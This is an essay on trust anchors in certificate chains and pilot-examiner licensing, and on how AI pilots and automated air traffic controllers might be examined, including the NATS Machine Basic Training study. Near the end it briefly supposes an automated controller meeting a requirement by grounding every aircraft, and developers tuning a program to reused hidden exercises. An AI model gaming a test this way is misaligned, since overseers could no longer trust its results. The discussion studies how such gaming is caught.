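# Trust Anchors and Circular Validation When Machines Certify Other Machines

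## Trust anchors and how human examiners are certified

A trust anchor is something that people accept without a certificate from any other link in a chain, and on which the rest of the chain depends. The term comes from computer security, but testing and licensing systems have trust anchors too. For example, a law empowers an aviation authority to appoint senior examiners, who pass other examiners, who then pass pilots. Trust anchors have become an issue for artificial intelligence because engineers now use automated systems to train and test other automated systems. Researchers have built an automated flight instructor and examiner for AI pilots, which are programs that fly an aircraft. A pass from such an examiner is only as reliable as the examiner, so someone must have established that the examiner is sound.

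For any examiner, we can ask who examined them, and then who examined that examiner. This chain can go on forever, loop back so that examiners vouch for each other, directly or through others, or stop at something people accept on other grounds. In philosophy, the same three options for justifying beliefs are known as Agrippa's trilemma, and each has its defenders. Only the third works for a licensing system, because an endless chain would need an endless supply of examiners, and a closed circle would let two incompetent examiners certify each other. Working systems therefore stop somewhere, but they differ in where they stop and in how good the reasons are for accepting that point.

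### Terms

The *candidate* is the person or system being trained or examined. The *instructor* trains the candidate, and the *examiner* decides whether the candidate passes; either may be a person or a machine. A *rule-based examiner* is a program that applies criteria people have written down, such as a requirement that an aircraft touch down within a certain distance of a mark. An *AI-based examiner* uses a trained model to reach its verdicts, and its criteria may not be written down.

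Testers evaluate an examiner by comparing its verdicts with *reference judgments*, which are verdicts or measured outcomes that they treat as correct. *Reliability* is the extent to which two examiners, or one examiner on two days, give the same verdict on the same flight. *Validity* is the extent to which the verdicts measure what they should. Examiners who all passed pilots for having a calm radio voice would be reliable, but their verdicts would have little validity as a measure of flying skill.

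A *false pass* occurs when a candidate passes despite having the fault the examination is meant to find. Some false passes happen by chance, but others come from a *shared blind spot*, a class of faults that the candidate and examiner both fail to recognise for a common reason, such as having the same teacher or training data. *Circular validation* relies on evidence that is sound only if the thing being validated is already reliable. For example, an examiner tested against its own reference judgments would agree with them almost perfectly, whether or not those judgments were right.

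Aviation authorities also distinguish between certifying a product and licensing an operator. An authority certifies an aircraft type by judging the design against requirements, and the finding covers every aircraft built to that design. It licenses a pilot after an examiner has watched that person perform, and the licence covers only that person. An AI pilot fits neither practice well, since a manufacturer builds it and can copy it like a product, yet it does work for which people need a licence. The word "certificate" can be confusing because European rules also use it in licensing, where an "instructor certificate" or "examiner certificate" entitles a person to teach or test. In computer security, a certificate is a signed statement about a cryptographic key.

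### Certificate chains

Public-key cryptography gives each party a pair of keys. The owner keeps the private key secret and signs messages with it, and anyone who has the matching public key can check the signature. A successful check shows that the holder of the private key signed the message and that nobody has altered it since. It does not show who the holder is, because a stranger can quickly generate a pair of keys and claim to be a bank.

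The remedy is a certificate, which *PKIX Certificate and CRL Profile* (Cooper, 2008) describes as a data structure that binds a public key to a person or system. A certification authority, an organisation that vouches for such bindings, signs the certificate. This moves the problem up one level, because the user now needs an assured copy of the authority's own public key. A user without one needs another certificate, in which a second authority vouches for the first authority's key.

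Suppose a browser connects to a bank. The bank's server presents a certificate that contains the bank's name and public key, signed by authority B. The browser has no assured copy of B's key, so it needs another certificate, in which authority A has signed B's key. A's key came with the browser. The browser uses A's key to check the signature on B's certificate, then uses B's key to check the signature on the bank's. It also checks that both certificates are still in force. Cooper calls such a chain a certification path and says chains are necessary because users start out with assured copies of only a few authorities' keys.

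In this example, A is the root authority and its key is the trust anchor. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure* (Cooper, Dzambasow and colleagues, 2005), a guide for developers of path-building software, defines a trust anchor as a trusted public key together with the name of the entity that holds the private key. The definition in *Trust Anchor Management Requirements* (Reddy and Wallace, 2010) also includes data that limits what the anchor may be used to verify.

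Software commonly stores the root's key in a certificate too, called the root certificate. Since no authority stands above the root, the root signs this certificate itself, and software checks the signature with the key inside the certificate. The check succeeds for an honest root, but also for an impostor who creates a key pair and signs a certificate in the root's name, so it cannot distinguish the two. Reddy and Wallace conclude that self-signed certificates "provide no useful means of establishing the validity of the information" in them. To establish validity, someone typically computes a fingerprint of the certificate, a short string that would change if the certificate changed, and compares it with the fingerprint that an authoritative source gives out separately. This comparison is useful, but it still depends on trusting the source of the fingerprint.

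Reddy and Wallace stress that trust anchors have "only local significance", meaning that each user, or someone who manages the user's system, decides which ones to install. An anchor need not be at the top of a hierarchy. Cooper allows a path to start from an authority in the user's own organisation, which in some settings is the one the user has most reason to trust. An anchor's scope also matters. In an example from Reddy and Wallace, an administrator puts a time-stamping service's key in a store that several applications share, and those applications may then accept it as a voucher for things unrelated to time-stamping.

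Browsers carry many anchors at once. Cooper and colleagues counted dozens to more than a hundred in the popular browsers of 2005, and warned that an attacker who obtains the private key of any one of them may compromise the entire system. A longer list lets the user verify more sites and adds more points at which a single failure is enough. (Withdrawing an anchor that has failed is a problem of its own.)

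Authorities can also certify each other, in what Cooper and colleagues call a mesh. Their example has six authorities and 22 certificates, with 5,092,429 different paths from one of the authorities to a single user of another. Path-building software has to watch for loops. Mutual recognition among accreditation bodies has a similar structure. A mesh is not quite circular, though, because each user starts from the authority that issued the user's own certificate and accepts that authority without proof from the others. Without that starting point, six authorities that vouch for each other give an outsider no reason to believe any of them.

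The comparison with licensing is limited because a chain of human examiners has to certify competence, and every link in it depends on somebody's judgment. A signature either matches or it does not, and a certificate for a bank's key doesn't certify that the bank is solvent.

### From the candidate up to the law

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) publishes the EU's rules for pilots with its own guidance, and together they describe a chain of this kind in detail. In the chain for a private pilot licence, the level directly above the candidate consists of the instructor who teaches her to fly and the examiner who conducts the final flight, known as the skill test.

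EASA's *FCL.905.FI FI* sets out how a pilot becomes a flight instructor. An applicant who wants to teach on aeroplanes and has no commercial licence needs, among other things, 200 hours of flight time, including 150 in command. The applicant takes a flight test with a qualified instructor, then a training course with at least 30 hours of flight instruction, and then an assessment of competence. A draft amendment on the website of Norway's aviation authority, Luftfartstilsynet (2019), defines this assessment as a demonstration of "skills, knowledge and attitude" for an instructor or examiner certificate. A new instructor works under another instructor's supervision and may not send a student on a first solo flight. On aeroplanes, this restriction ends once the new instructor has taught for 100 hours and supervised 25 student solo flights.

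Instructors who train other instructors need 500 hours of teaching experience and a pass from a flight instructor examiner, so the certification of instructors depends on examiners. EASA's *Flight Examiner Manual* (2023) describes such an assessment for helicopter instructors. The applicant gives a lesson while an examiner with at least three years' experience observes, sometimes from the student's seat. The examiner assesses both the applicant's teaching and the applicant's judgment of the trainee's performance. The two confer before the applicant debriefs the trainee, so that the trainee does not leave with a wrong assessment.

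Examiners have usually earned the qualification they test others for. EASA's *FCL.1000 Examiner certificates* generally requires pilot examiners to hold a licence equivalent to the one they test for, and the right to instruct for it. Applicants then take a standardisation course, in which they conduct at least two tests in the role of examiner. Finally, they run an entire test, from briefing to paperwork, in front of an inspector from the national aviation authority or a senior examiner authorised by it. The candidate may be a pilot who needs the test anyway, or the inspector may play the part.

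Before the pilot learns the result, the inspector discusses it with the examiner applicant. The inspector's own view of the flight in effect serves as the reference judgment. Agreement between the two is evidence of reliability, but it is evidence of validity only to the extent that the inspector is right. Instrument readings alone cannot settle the result. EASA's guidance refers examiners to numerical flight tolerances, but it also tells them to allow for turbulence and to fail a pilot who completes an exercise with poor airmanship or rough handling.

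For the levels above, Switzerland's Federal Office of Civil Aviation (FOCA) describes its practice in unusual detail. FOCA (2025) appoints senior examiners from among examiners who have at least three years' experience or have conducted at least 30 tests. Candidates take a one-day course, and an inspector then assesses them while they assess an examiner who is judging a pilot's flying.

FOCA also lets an authorised senior examiner take the inspector's place in this arrangement, so senior examiners can approve new examiners at their own level. This would be circular if the group chose its own members, but FOCA assigns the senior examiners and has a contract with each of them. That gives the group a starting point outside itself, like the users' starting points in a mesh.

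Certification relies on watching someone fly at the bottom of the chain, and increasingly on reputation and appointment towards the top. Before the standardisation course, FOCA gives would-be examiners two written tests with a pass mark of 75 per cent, then an interview, with a psychologist present, about character, loyalty and integrity, trustworthiness and personal appearance. Senior examiners must have the respect of the aviation community and a relationship of mutual trust with the inspector. They should not hold a management post at an airline or flight school, because of the conflict of interest. Few of these criteria can be measured as directly as a landing.

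According to FOCA's *Flight examination*, its inspectors, or examiners whom it appoints, supervise and assess the examinations required for every pilot's licence. FOCA draws its powers from EU aviation regulations and Swiss ordinances. The law is therefore the trust anchor for who may issue a licence, and the legislature does not have to pass a flight examination to make that law.

Although the law determines who decides, it doesn't ensure that they decide well. A properly appointed authority could adopt a useless test, and every licence it issued would still be legally valid. Confidence in its verdicts has to come from outside the chain, as confidence in a root certificate does. For pilots, it comes largely from how licence holders later perform in the air. This check is slow and indirect because accidents are rare and have many causes besides a bad examination.

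### Keeping the examiner apart from the instructor

If flight instructors could examine their own students, a pass would rest on one person's judgment and on that person's wish to see the teaching succeed. The current European rule, FCL.1005, bars examiners from testing an applicant for a licence, rating or certificate, or assessing their competence, if they gave that applicant more than 25 per cent of the required flight instruction. The aeroplane instructors' course includes at least 30 hours of flight instruction, so on a 30-hour course, an examiner who taught an applicant for more than seven and a half hours may not assess that applicant.

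A further clause bars examiners from any test or check in which they feel their objectivity may be affected. EASA's guidance mentions relatives, friends, economic interests and political affiliations. This clause covers more than the 25 per cent limit, since it includes the proficiency checks that pilots take to keep a rating current. It also leaves the decision to the examiner, who is less likely than others to notice his own bias.

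Regulators have also set limits other than 25 per cent. A pilot on the forum thread *Examiner Testing Own Student* quotes an earlier version of FCL.1005 that barred examiners from testing anyone to whom they had given any instruction towards the licence. The EU limit for balloons is 50 per cent, according to Balloonwiki's copy of *BFCL.405 Limitation of privileges in case of vested interests*. Britain allows 50 per cent for gliders, and the CAA's *GM1 SFCL.405(a) Limitation of privileges in case of vested Interests* advises spreading that instruction over the course and keeping it away from the end. None of these texts bases its limit on data about examiners' errors. The limits for balloons and gliders may be higher because there are few examiners in those fields, and a strict separation could leave a candidate with nobody to test them.

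These rules are all titled "vested interests", and they guard against those better than against honest error. Two people can be independent by every measure in the regulation and still make the same mistake. Suppose an instructor teaches the wrong way to recover from a stall, and the student performs it exactly as taught. If the instructor were also the examiner, he would pass her, and the rule prevents that. But another examiner who learned the same wrong recovery at the same flying school would pass her too. The rule allows this because it is based on hours spent with the candidate and doesn't consider who taught the examiner.

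### The first instructor on a new aircraft type

When a manufacturer brings out a new type of aircraft, the ordinary rules produce a deadlock. A pilot needs instruction and a skill test to get a rating for the type. The instructor and the examiner must already hold that rating, but at first nobody does.

EASA's *FCL.900 Instructor certificates* permits the national authority to issue a specific certificate for flight instruction when a new aircraft makes the normal requirements impossible to meet. The Armenian authority's guidance, GDCA's *Annex I AMC & GM to Part*, explains that without such a certificate the first instruction courses could not take place. An older EASA draft of the instructor rule limited the certificate to one year at most and to the flights needed to introduce the aircraft type. It also required holders to meet the normal prerequisites before applying for an ordinary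 certificate. The examiner rules now in force contain a similar exception, also limited to one year.

Suppose an authority needs the first instructor and examiner for a new type of aircraft. It picks two people with long experience on a comparable aircraft and gives each a special certificate. The instructor trains the first group of pilots on the new type, and the examiner tests them. Some of these pilots later qualify as instructors in the normal way, and a few eventually become examiners. Once the special certificates expire, the chain for the new type looks like any other, because a properly qualified person tests every pilot. But all their qualifications trace back to two people who were never trained or tested on that aircraft under the ordinary rules.

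The special certificate rests partly on law, since the regulation empowers the authority to issue it. It also rests on the holder's earlier certificates. EASA advises authorities to give it only to people who are already examiners on something else, so the new chain branches off an old one. Finally, it rests on a judgment about similarity, as EASA recommends preferring people with experience on aircraft that have, for example, the same kind and number of engines or rotors and are "of the same order of mass or technology". This assumes that skill in flying one aircraft, and in judging others who fly it, carries over to similar aircraft.

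Considerable experience supports that assumption, and the time limit keeps the exception small. The assumption is weakest when an aircraft is new in a way that affects how it is flown, because the examiner's old habits may be wrong and no one yet has the experience to notice. Authorities can at least list engines and compare weights to judge whether aircraft are similar. They have no such criteria for the first examiner, human or automated, of an AI pilot, and it is much less clear which earlier experience would count as experience on a similar type.

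## Human examiners judging a machine

The simplest first examiner for an AI pilot is someone who already examines human pilots. The authority has certified her, she has a syllabus and test exercises, and she can watch a machine fly much as she watches a student. But her experience is with people, so it is only relevant if a test designed for people is also valid for machines. Researchers in Stuttgart have proposed training and checking AI pilots this way, and a British group has tried the approach on programs that do the work of air traffic controllers.

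### Software or operator

Aviation authorities normally treat a program on board an aircraft as part of the product. Under a guidance document for aircraft software called DO-178C, the developer writes requirements for the software and then shows that the code meets them. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) explains that this process has a gap for machine learning, because it is hard to map lines of code to requirements. In an ordinary autopilot, an engineer can point to the lines that limit the angle of bank. A neural network's behaviour comes from numbers adjusted during training, and usually none of them corresponds to the limit on bank.

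*How To Demonstrate AI System's Safety*, an opinion piece in Aviation Week, suggests certifying neural networks the way authorities certify pilots. On a check ride, the examiner judges a pilot by watching her fly. Nobody records the activity of her neurons, and nobody would know how to interpret it.

Regulators have so far preferred to treat AI as software. A presentation by the US Federal Aviation Administration (2024) lists "avoid personification" among the agency's principles for AI safety. Halldale's *Sorry Siri, Apologies Alexa, You Cannot Be a Virtual Co-Pilot* quotes the agency's advice to treat AI "as an algorithm or computer, not as a human". EASA also treats AI as part of a product. It applies its AI guidance to certification projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for features the ordinary rules don't cover.

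Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, calls licensing AI as an operator a promising direction for research but not a near-term solution. Much of his argument concerns how copies of software differ from human operators. Human operators vary, so a fault in one is unlikely to be shared by all, but testing each of them in depth would be impractical. Every copy of a program may share a fault, but developers can test one copy for as long as they like and apply the findings to the rest. Software standards take advantage of this, unlike a short practical test.

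The two approaches can be used together. London and Danks, in *Regulating Autonomous Systems*, point out that a self-driving car would typically need approval both as a vehicle and as a driver.

### The Stuttgart proposal

Regli and Annighoefer (2022), in *An Anthropomorphic Approach to establish an Additional Layer of Trustworthiness*, propose examining the AI pilot in addition to assuring its software. The approach is "anthropomorphic" because the AI pilot goes through the kind of training and checking that a human pilot does. The examination is a black-box test, which judges what the system does without looking at how it works inside. According to the Age of AI podcast episode *Would You Fly With an AI Pilot?*, Regli has flown both airliners and Swiss Air Force drones.

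Regli and Annighoefer's test starts with the finished machine pilot's performance. They contrast this top-down approach with the regulators' own initiatives, which start with the quality of the training data and the development process. Their test also relies on an existing regulatory framework, so its first trust anchors would be the ones that support human licences.

A later presentation, ILS Stuttgart's *Trusting AI Pilots?*, describes research at the University of Stuttgart that built on this idea. The group used a commercial flight simulator to write training scenarios ranging from basic manoeuvres to complex emergencies. They hope to find flaws in an AI pilot's performance and to learn whether such training makes people trust it more. They leave open whether the training could lead to a licence. Because they assumed that an AI pilot needs far more repetitions than a person, they automated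 both the instructor and the examiner. Evidence about human examiners therefore has to come from air traffic control.

### Machine Basic Training

NATS, which provides air traffic control in Britain, trains new controllers at its own college. It has worked with the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute to adapt the college's first course for use with computer programs. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) calls the result Machine Basic Training.

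The human course lasts five months. Trainees study law, weather, aircraft performance and radio procedure in the classroom, and control traffic in about 30 simulator exercises with an instructor's guidance. The exercises are set in Medway, a fictional block of airspace designed to be challenging. Instructors grade six competencies: safety, controlling, planning, coordination with neighbouring sectors, communication, and human factors, which include a trainee's attitude and resilience after mistakes.

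A UK regulation sets the training requirements for the course, the Civil Aviation Authority adds detail, and NATS assigns each objective to a method of teaching and assessment. For the machine version, the researchers kept the 39 objectives that an assessor can judge from practical work, such as identifying separation problems. They left out subjects like aviation law, which written and oral exams cover for trainees.

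The researchers narrowed the scope further in 15 workshops with controllers and instructors. They dropped communication and human factors because the programs send instructions through a software interface rather than by radio. They kept coordination only in part because the exercises fix in advance the level at which each aircraft should leave the sector. A pass would therefore cover four of the six competencies.

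The programs control traffic in BluebirdDT, a detailed software model of British airspace. Developers can run the roughly 30 training exercises as often as they like, but the final exercises are hidden from them, as they are from human trainees. The examination is three 30-minute runs. An instructor watches each run, grades every competency on a four-point scale from "not achieved" to "fully achieved", and writes a report with the evidence for each grade.

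A certified assessor then considers the reports together and marks each competency satisfactory or unsatisfactory. A candidate needs a satisfactory grade in every competency to pass. There is no fixed pass mark. A small isolated error will probably not fail a candidate, but a pattern of errors may.

The group examined two prototypes. Hawk follows rules that its developers drew from interviews with experts, instructors' comments and training materials. Falcon plans a path for each aircraft and uses an optimisation algorithm to adjust the paths until they are safe and efficient. Neither is a neural network trained on data, so both are easier to inspect than the machines that motivate this kind of examination.

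| Program and date | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Hawk, January 2025 | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory | Satisfactory | Satisfactory |

Falcon did well on coordination because its developers had made the agreed exit levels a constraint on its plans. Hawk improved after its developers revised it using the assessor's comments. In January, it missed exit levels three times, once by a wide margin. In August, every aircraft left at the agreed level, and Hawk positioned aircraft earlier to avoid conflicts.

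Some of this improvement may be specific to the exercises. Carvell and colleagues describe only three final exercises, so the August examination apparently reused the ones from January. By then the developers had read detailed reports on Hawk's mistakes in them. If so, they could have corrected those mistakes without making Hawk better at other exercises, and testing it on new ones would show how much it had improved in general.

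### Why both programs failed on safety

In the Basic course, controllers must keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. The assessor found no loss of separation in any of Falcon's exercises and noted that Hawk had maintained separation throughout. Both programs still failed on safety because the course requires controllers to *ensure* separation, which means that the instructions they have already given should keep the aircraft apart even if they give no more.

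Suppose two aircraft are on crossing tracks, and the lower one needs to climb through the other's level. One controller predicts that they will pass six miles apart and clears the lower aircraft to climb all the way. Another uses the method the course teaches, which is to clear it to a level 1,000 feet below the other aircraft and let it climb further once they have passed. If everything goes as predicted, both controllers keep the aircraft separated. But if the wind changes or a pilot responds late, the first controller has to notice the problem and step in, while the second controller's aircraft remain 1,000 feet apart.

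The assessor noted multiple situations in which Falcon had not ensured safety. For Hawk, the comments record six failures to ensure separation and one unsafe instruction. A scoring program that counted only losses of separation would have detected no fault in either. This is the study's best evidence for human examiners, because they found a fault that had not yet had consequences.

Carvell and colleagues justify the standard by uncertainties such as how quickly a pilot will respond and whether the wind will change. A program can't control these, which weakens but doesn't eliminate the objection that the standard is designed for people, who get distracted, and that a program that checks every aircraft every second can safely leave more for later.

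### Whether the instructors agreed

A verdict is of little use if it depends on which instructor gives it. To test for this, the researchers had at least seven instructors independently score replays of each of 19 runs in BluebirdDT. The runs lasted about 30 minutes each, and some were by human trainees and some by programs.

The researchers report a mean Spearman's rho of 0.59. This statistic measures how closely two instructors' rankings of the runs match, based on the scores each gave. It is 1 if the rankings are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. At 0.59, two instructors usually agree about which of two runs was better but disagree fairly often. Squaring 0.59 gives 0.35, so one instructor's ranking accounts for about a third of the variation in another's.

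The reported Kendall's W, which measures agreement across the whole panel from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), is also 0.64. It is not really separate evidence from the mean rho, because when *m* instructors all rank the same runs, the mean rho equals (*m*W − 1)/(*m* − 1). For seven instructors and a W of 0.64, that is 0.58.

When the researchers repeatedly shuffled the instructors' scores at random, the agreement was much lower. Chance therefore does not explain the original agreement, but beating chance is a low bar for an examination. Carvell and colleagues call the agreement strong because individual scores were close to the most common score, but "moderate" seems a fairer description of the correlations. Their more useful finding is that instructors scored programs about as consistently as they scored human trainees.

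The test covered only instructors' scores for single runs. An assessor reaches the final verdict after reading three reports. Combining reports should even out some of the differences between instructors, but the study doesn't measure whether two assessors would reach the same verdict on the same candidate. Agreement between instructors also doesn't show that their scores are right. They all work at one college and teach one method, so they could all overlook the same fault in a machine.

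### What the verdicts rest on

The examination has four main trust anchors: the syllabus, the assessors, the hidden exercises and the simulator.

The syllabus has legal authority and a record of use with people, but it covers only the start of a controller's education. Trainees who pass need further training before they get a licence. A program that passed would have demonstrated the fundamentals in fictional airspace, without radio communication. The assessors are certified under the same system to judge human trainees, but nobody has certified them to judge machines. The agreement test is the nearest substitute for that certification.

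The hidden exercises guard against a program that does well only on traffic its developers have prepared it for. They work only while they stay hidden, so reusing them would weaken the test. NATS owns them and does not publish them, so outsiders can't check whether they are hard enough or cover the right situations. The researchers plan to release an open set of similar exercises, which others could check. Developers could also practise on that set, so an examiner would still need to keep some exercises hidden.

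The researchers checked the simulator more directly than the other three. If aircraft flew differently in BluebirdDT than in the college's simulators, a conflict designed into an exercise might disappear, or a new one might arise. The researchers took records of trainees' exercises from November 2024 to June 2025, gave BluebirdDT the same instructions and starting conditions, and compared the resulting flight paths with the recorded ones. Instructors suggested a tolerance of 2.5 nautical miles horizontally and 500 feet vertically, half the required separation in each direction.

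In the three final exercises, 100, 97.9 and 92.1 per cent of aircraft stayed within the tolerance. The average horizontal error was about a quarter of a mile or less, and the average vertical error was under 40 feet. The researchers checked by hand that the remaining aircraft's differences did not create or remove a conflict. They left out aircraft that had received types of instruction the programs don't use. These results are good evidence that the programs were given nearly the same examination as the trainees. But they come from comparing one simulator with another, so they rely on the college's simulators being realistic enough.

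### Whether a test for people measures machines

Examinations for people leave out much that examiners can take for granted. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) gives several examples. Nobody tests whether a pilot knows that passengers need time to fasten their seat belts, or whether she would avoid crashing on purpose. She may recognise a sound as bad without having heard it before. She would notice if a wing came off, though no rule tells her to keep checking the wings. Designers of an AI pilot would have to provide for all of this, and an examination that doesn't test it would not reveal what they had left out.

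Some tests designed for people also measure something different when a machine takes them. A written exam works for people because their memory is limited, so they need some understanding of the subject to answer the questions. A program could store all the answers and still be unable to apply any of them, so the same paper recommends testing knowledge through scenarios. Other tests become largely unnecessary, such as FOCA's interview about character, since a program has no ego that would make it resent criticism.

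Machines can also meet a requirement in ways that no trainee would try. An automated controller could keep the airspace free of conflicts by grounding every aircraft. Machine Basic Training rules this out by requiring aircraft to leave the sector at agreed levels, but assessors can only rule out the shortcuts they think of or happen to see.

An accident in San Francisco may show how a machine's failures can differ from a human's. Fortune (2024) reports that a human-driven vehicle knocked a pedestrian into the path of a self-driving Cruise car, which then dragged the pedestrian to the side of the road, causing serious injuries. Most human drivers who knew they had hit someone would probably stop where they were. Driving tests don't check whether a candidate would do so, and they hardly need to when the candidate is human.

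The examination is also too short to show that serious failures are rare. If they occur at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−λ*T*), which falls to 5 per cent when λ is about 3/*T*. The three runs last an hour and a half in total, so even if no serious failures occurred, the examiners could not rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, a rate just below two per hour. Lohn gives failure rates that roughly correspond to aviation's assurance levels, from one in a thousand hours to one in a billion. Showing even the first by observation alone would take about 3,000 hours without a failure.

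The same arithmetic applies to a human trainee, but nobody asks trainees for 3,000 hours. Examiners need only an hour and a half because they already know a lot about people. The trainee's instructors have watched her for months, and someone who handles three varied exercises well is unlikely to do something bizarre in the fourth. Human examinations rely heavily on this background knowledge, which may not apply to a machine.

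Human licences also rely on new holders continuing to learn. Fortune (2015) reports the argument that a driverless car, unlike a teenager, won't become better prepared for bad conditions by driving in good ones. The car would need a software upgrade from its manufacturer, although the article notes that machine learning could change this. An upgrade creates another problem, because the new version is not quite the one the examiner passed.

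Human examinations may still measure some of a machine's skills very well, and the comments on Hawk were specific enough for its developers to act on. But the direct way to validate an examination is to compare its results with how candidates later perform on the job. Programs that make controllers' decisions have no job performance to compare, because according to Carvell and colleagues no such system is in operation.

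### One layer among several

Supporters of the approach can reply that nobody proposes to rely on the examination alone. Regli and Annighoefer call their examination an additional layer, and ILS Stuttgart also presents human-like training and checking as an addition to software assurance. *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems*, from the American defence research institute IDA, concludes that licensing could support the use of autonomous systems, but only with other measures, including explicit safety requirements, mathematical methods during development, monitoring while the system runs, and periodic recertification of systems that learn.

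This reply is reasonable, but on this view a pass doesn't show that a machine is safe. Another layer has to find the faults that human candidates don't have. Software assurance is the obvious choice, but it is hard to apply to learned models, which was one reason for proposing the examination. Two incomplete layers are better than one if they miss different faults. But a fault that appears only in rare situations could get past both, because the examination doesn't include those situations and engineers can't trace the behaviour to any line of code.

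The examination is more useful for failing machines than for passing them. A program that can't ensure separation in a beginners' exercise isn't ready, whether or not its errors resemble a human's. Every overall verdict in the British study was a fail, so its results don't depend much on the assumption that the test carries over to machines, but the first pass will depend on it heavily. Henry Liu, an engineer at the University of Michigan, takes a similarly modest view of the driving test he proposes for self-driving cars. He told Fortune that companies ready for large-scale deployment should find a basic competency test easy, and acknowledged that no test could prevent all crashes.

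A pass may still impress the public more than it should. In *Driver's licenses for autonomous systems*, Pfotenhauer, Wentland and colleagues (2026) suggest that familiar routines like driving exams may build more trust in autonomous systems than technical checklists do. They may be right, but driving exams are familiar because of their record with human drivers. For a 2025 car show, organisers offered companies a "symbolic, PR-accompanied" handover of a driver's licence for automated driving, according to a slide deck from the Technical University of Munich (TUM, 2025). The testing company DEKRA was to test the driving functions beforehand, so the ceremony had some substance, but a spectator could easily have assumed that a car receiving a licence had shown everything a human driver's licence implies.

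## Rule-based instructors and examiners

The Stuttgart group used programs that follow written rules for both teaching and testing, because an AI pilot may need many repetitions. Anyone can read the rules, the same recording gets the same verdict every time, and engineers can trace each verdict to a line of code. Regli and Annighoefer note that aviation's certification rules impede software whose behaviour changes with experience. A rule-based examiner avoids that obstacle, even if the AI pilot it examines does not. Its reliability is close to perfect, but it is harder to show that its rules measure good flying.

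### The Stuttgart flight school

The school's lessons are scenarios written in a formal language, which has a fixed vocabulary and grammar that a program can read. Age of AI links to a paper about the language, *On Automation of Flight Training of AI Pilots*. When a human instructor tells a student to climb to 3,000 feet and level off, the student will work out the remaining details, but a program needs the starting altitude, the speed to hold, the target heading and the point at which the exercise ends. Once a scenario is in this form, developers can repeat it exactly or change one value at a time.

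Jafer, Chhaya and colleagues designed a separate scenario language for landings in *Formal Scenario Definition Language for Aviation*, starting from more than 100 keywords about aircraft, airports, weather and air traffic control. In their model, every aircraft has a pilot, a runway and a control tower, and it moves to the next stage of the landing when the controller grants clearance. They want software to check that a scenario is complete and consistent before turning it into a script for a simulator. Such a check could catch a landing with no runway, but not a complete and consistent scenario that teaches an unsafe approach speed.

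The *electronic Flight Instructor* (eFI) flies each scenario in the simulator as a demonstration, and the AI pilot learns by imitating it. This gives the AI pilot a sensible starting point, but the pilot will also copy any mistake in the demonstration.

After training, the *electronic Flight Examiner* (eFE) tests the AI pilot. It records the control inputs, the aircraft's attitude (pitch and bank) and its flight vector (direction and speed of movement). According to ILS Stuttgart, it assesses flight safety, stability, adherence to tolerances, the appropriateness of the control inputs, how fully the pilot achieved the mission, and economy. An AI pilot can do well on some of these criteria and badly on others. For example, it might stay within every tolerance while moving the controls violently back and forth, or fly smoothly to the wrong airport.

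To measure precision, the eFE takes the difference between each recorded value and its target, and computes the rolling mean and standard deviation of these differences. "Rolling" means that each calculation covers only the preceding stretch of flight, such as the previous minute. An average over a whole flight could hide a bad minute among fifty good ones.

ILS Stuttgart describes this design but reports no results and gives no rule for combining the six assessments into a pass or fail. An examiner that averaged the assessments could let good economy make up for a safety failure. Machine Basic Training prevents this by requiring a satisfactory grade in every competency.

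### Two pilots who are both 80 feet off

An invented example shows why the eFE needs both statistics. Two pilots have to hold 3,000 feet. One flies steadily at 3,080 feet, and the other alternates between 3,080 and 2,920.

| | Steady pilot | Alternating pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Differences from target (feet) | +80, +80, +80, +80 | +80, −80, +80, −80 |
| Mean | 80 | 0 |
| Standard deviation | 0 | 80 |
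| Largest difference | 80 | 80 |

An examiner that fails anyone whose mean is more than 50 feet from the target passes the alternating pilot, whose errors cancel out. An examiner that instead limits the standard deviation to 50 feet passes the steady pilot, who never varies. A third examiner, which only requires pilots to stay within 100 feet of the target, passes both. An examiner that applied both 50-foot limits would fail both pilots.

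Another option is the root mean square error, the square root of the average squared difference. Its square equals the mean squared plus the standard deviation squared, so it is 80 feet for both pilots. Both would therefore fail a 50-foot limit. But this number doesn't show what each pilot should correct. The steady pilot may have set the altimeter wrongly, while the alternating pilot is probably overcorrecting.

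The result also depends on the length of the rolling window. Suppose the alternating pilot spends 20 seconds high and then 20 seconds low. A 40-second window gives a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 80. A 10-second window falls within a single stretch half the time, and then it gives a mean of 80 or −80 and a standard deviation of 0, so the alternating pilot looks like a steady one. Someone has to choose the window and the limits to suit the situation, because an 80-foot error is minor in cruise but may be fatal just short of the runway.

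### Earlier automated assessment

Researchers have scored human pilots with similar numbers for decades. *Pilot performance assessment using a hybrid expert system and machine learning* (Delisle, Lodi and colleagues, 2023) mentions a performance index that the FAA's technical centre developed in 1984. It also lists measures that Rantanen and colleagues took from flight data recorders in 2007, including the standard deviation, the root mean square error, the number of deviations and the time spent out of tolerance.

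The US Army's Intelligent Flight Trainer, developed in the 1990s, both taught and assessed student helicopter pilots as they learned to hover in a simulator. One part made the simulated helicopter easier to fly and gradually withdrew this help as the student improved. Another part compared the flight with set limits and spoke reminders such as "watch your airspeed". *Intelligent Simulation-Based Tutor for Flight Training* (Remolina, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2004) reports a 1995 evaluation with one participant and no control group. The participant gradually needed less help to hover but flew the traffic pattern poorly, so this is weak evidence that the trainer worked.

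Its developers had also built the teaching method deep into the code. Studies with students showed that the method needed adjusting, but changing it meant rewriting the system, which Remolina and colleagues call somewhat brittle. For the successor, they designed a visual tool that lets instructors change the teaching themselves. This makes wrong rules easier to correct, but allows more people to introduce them.

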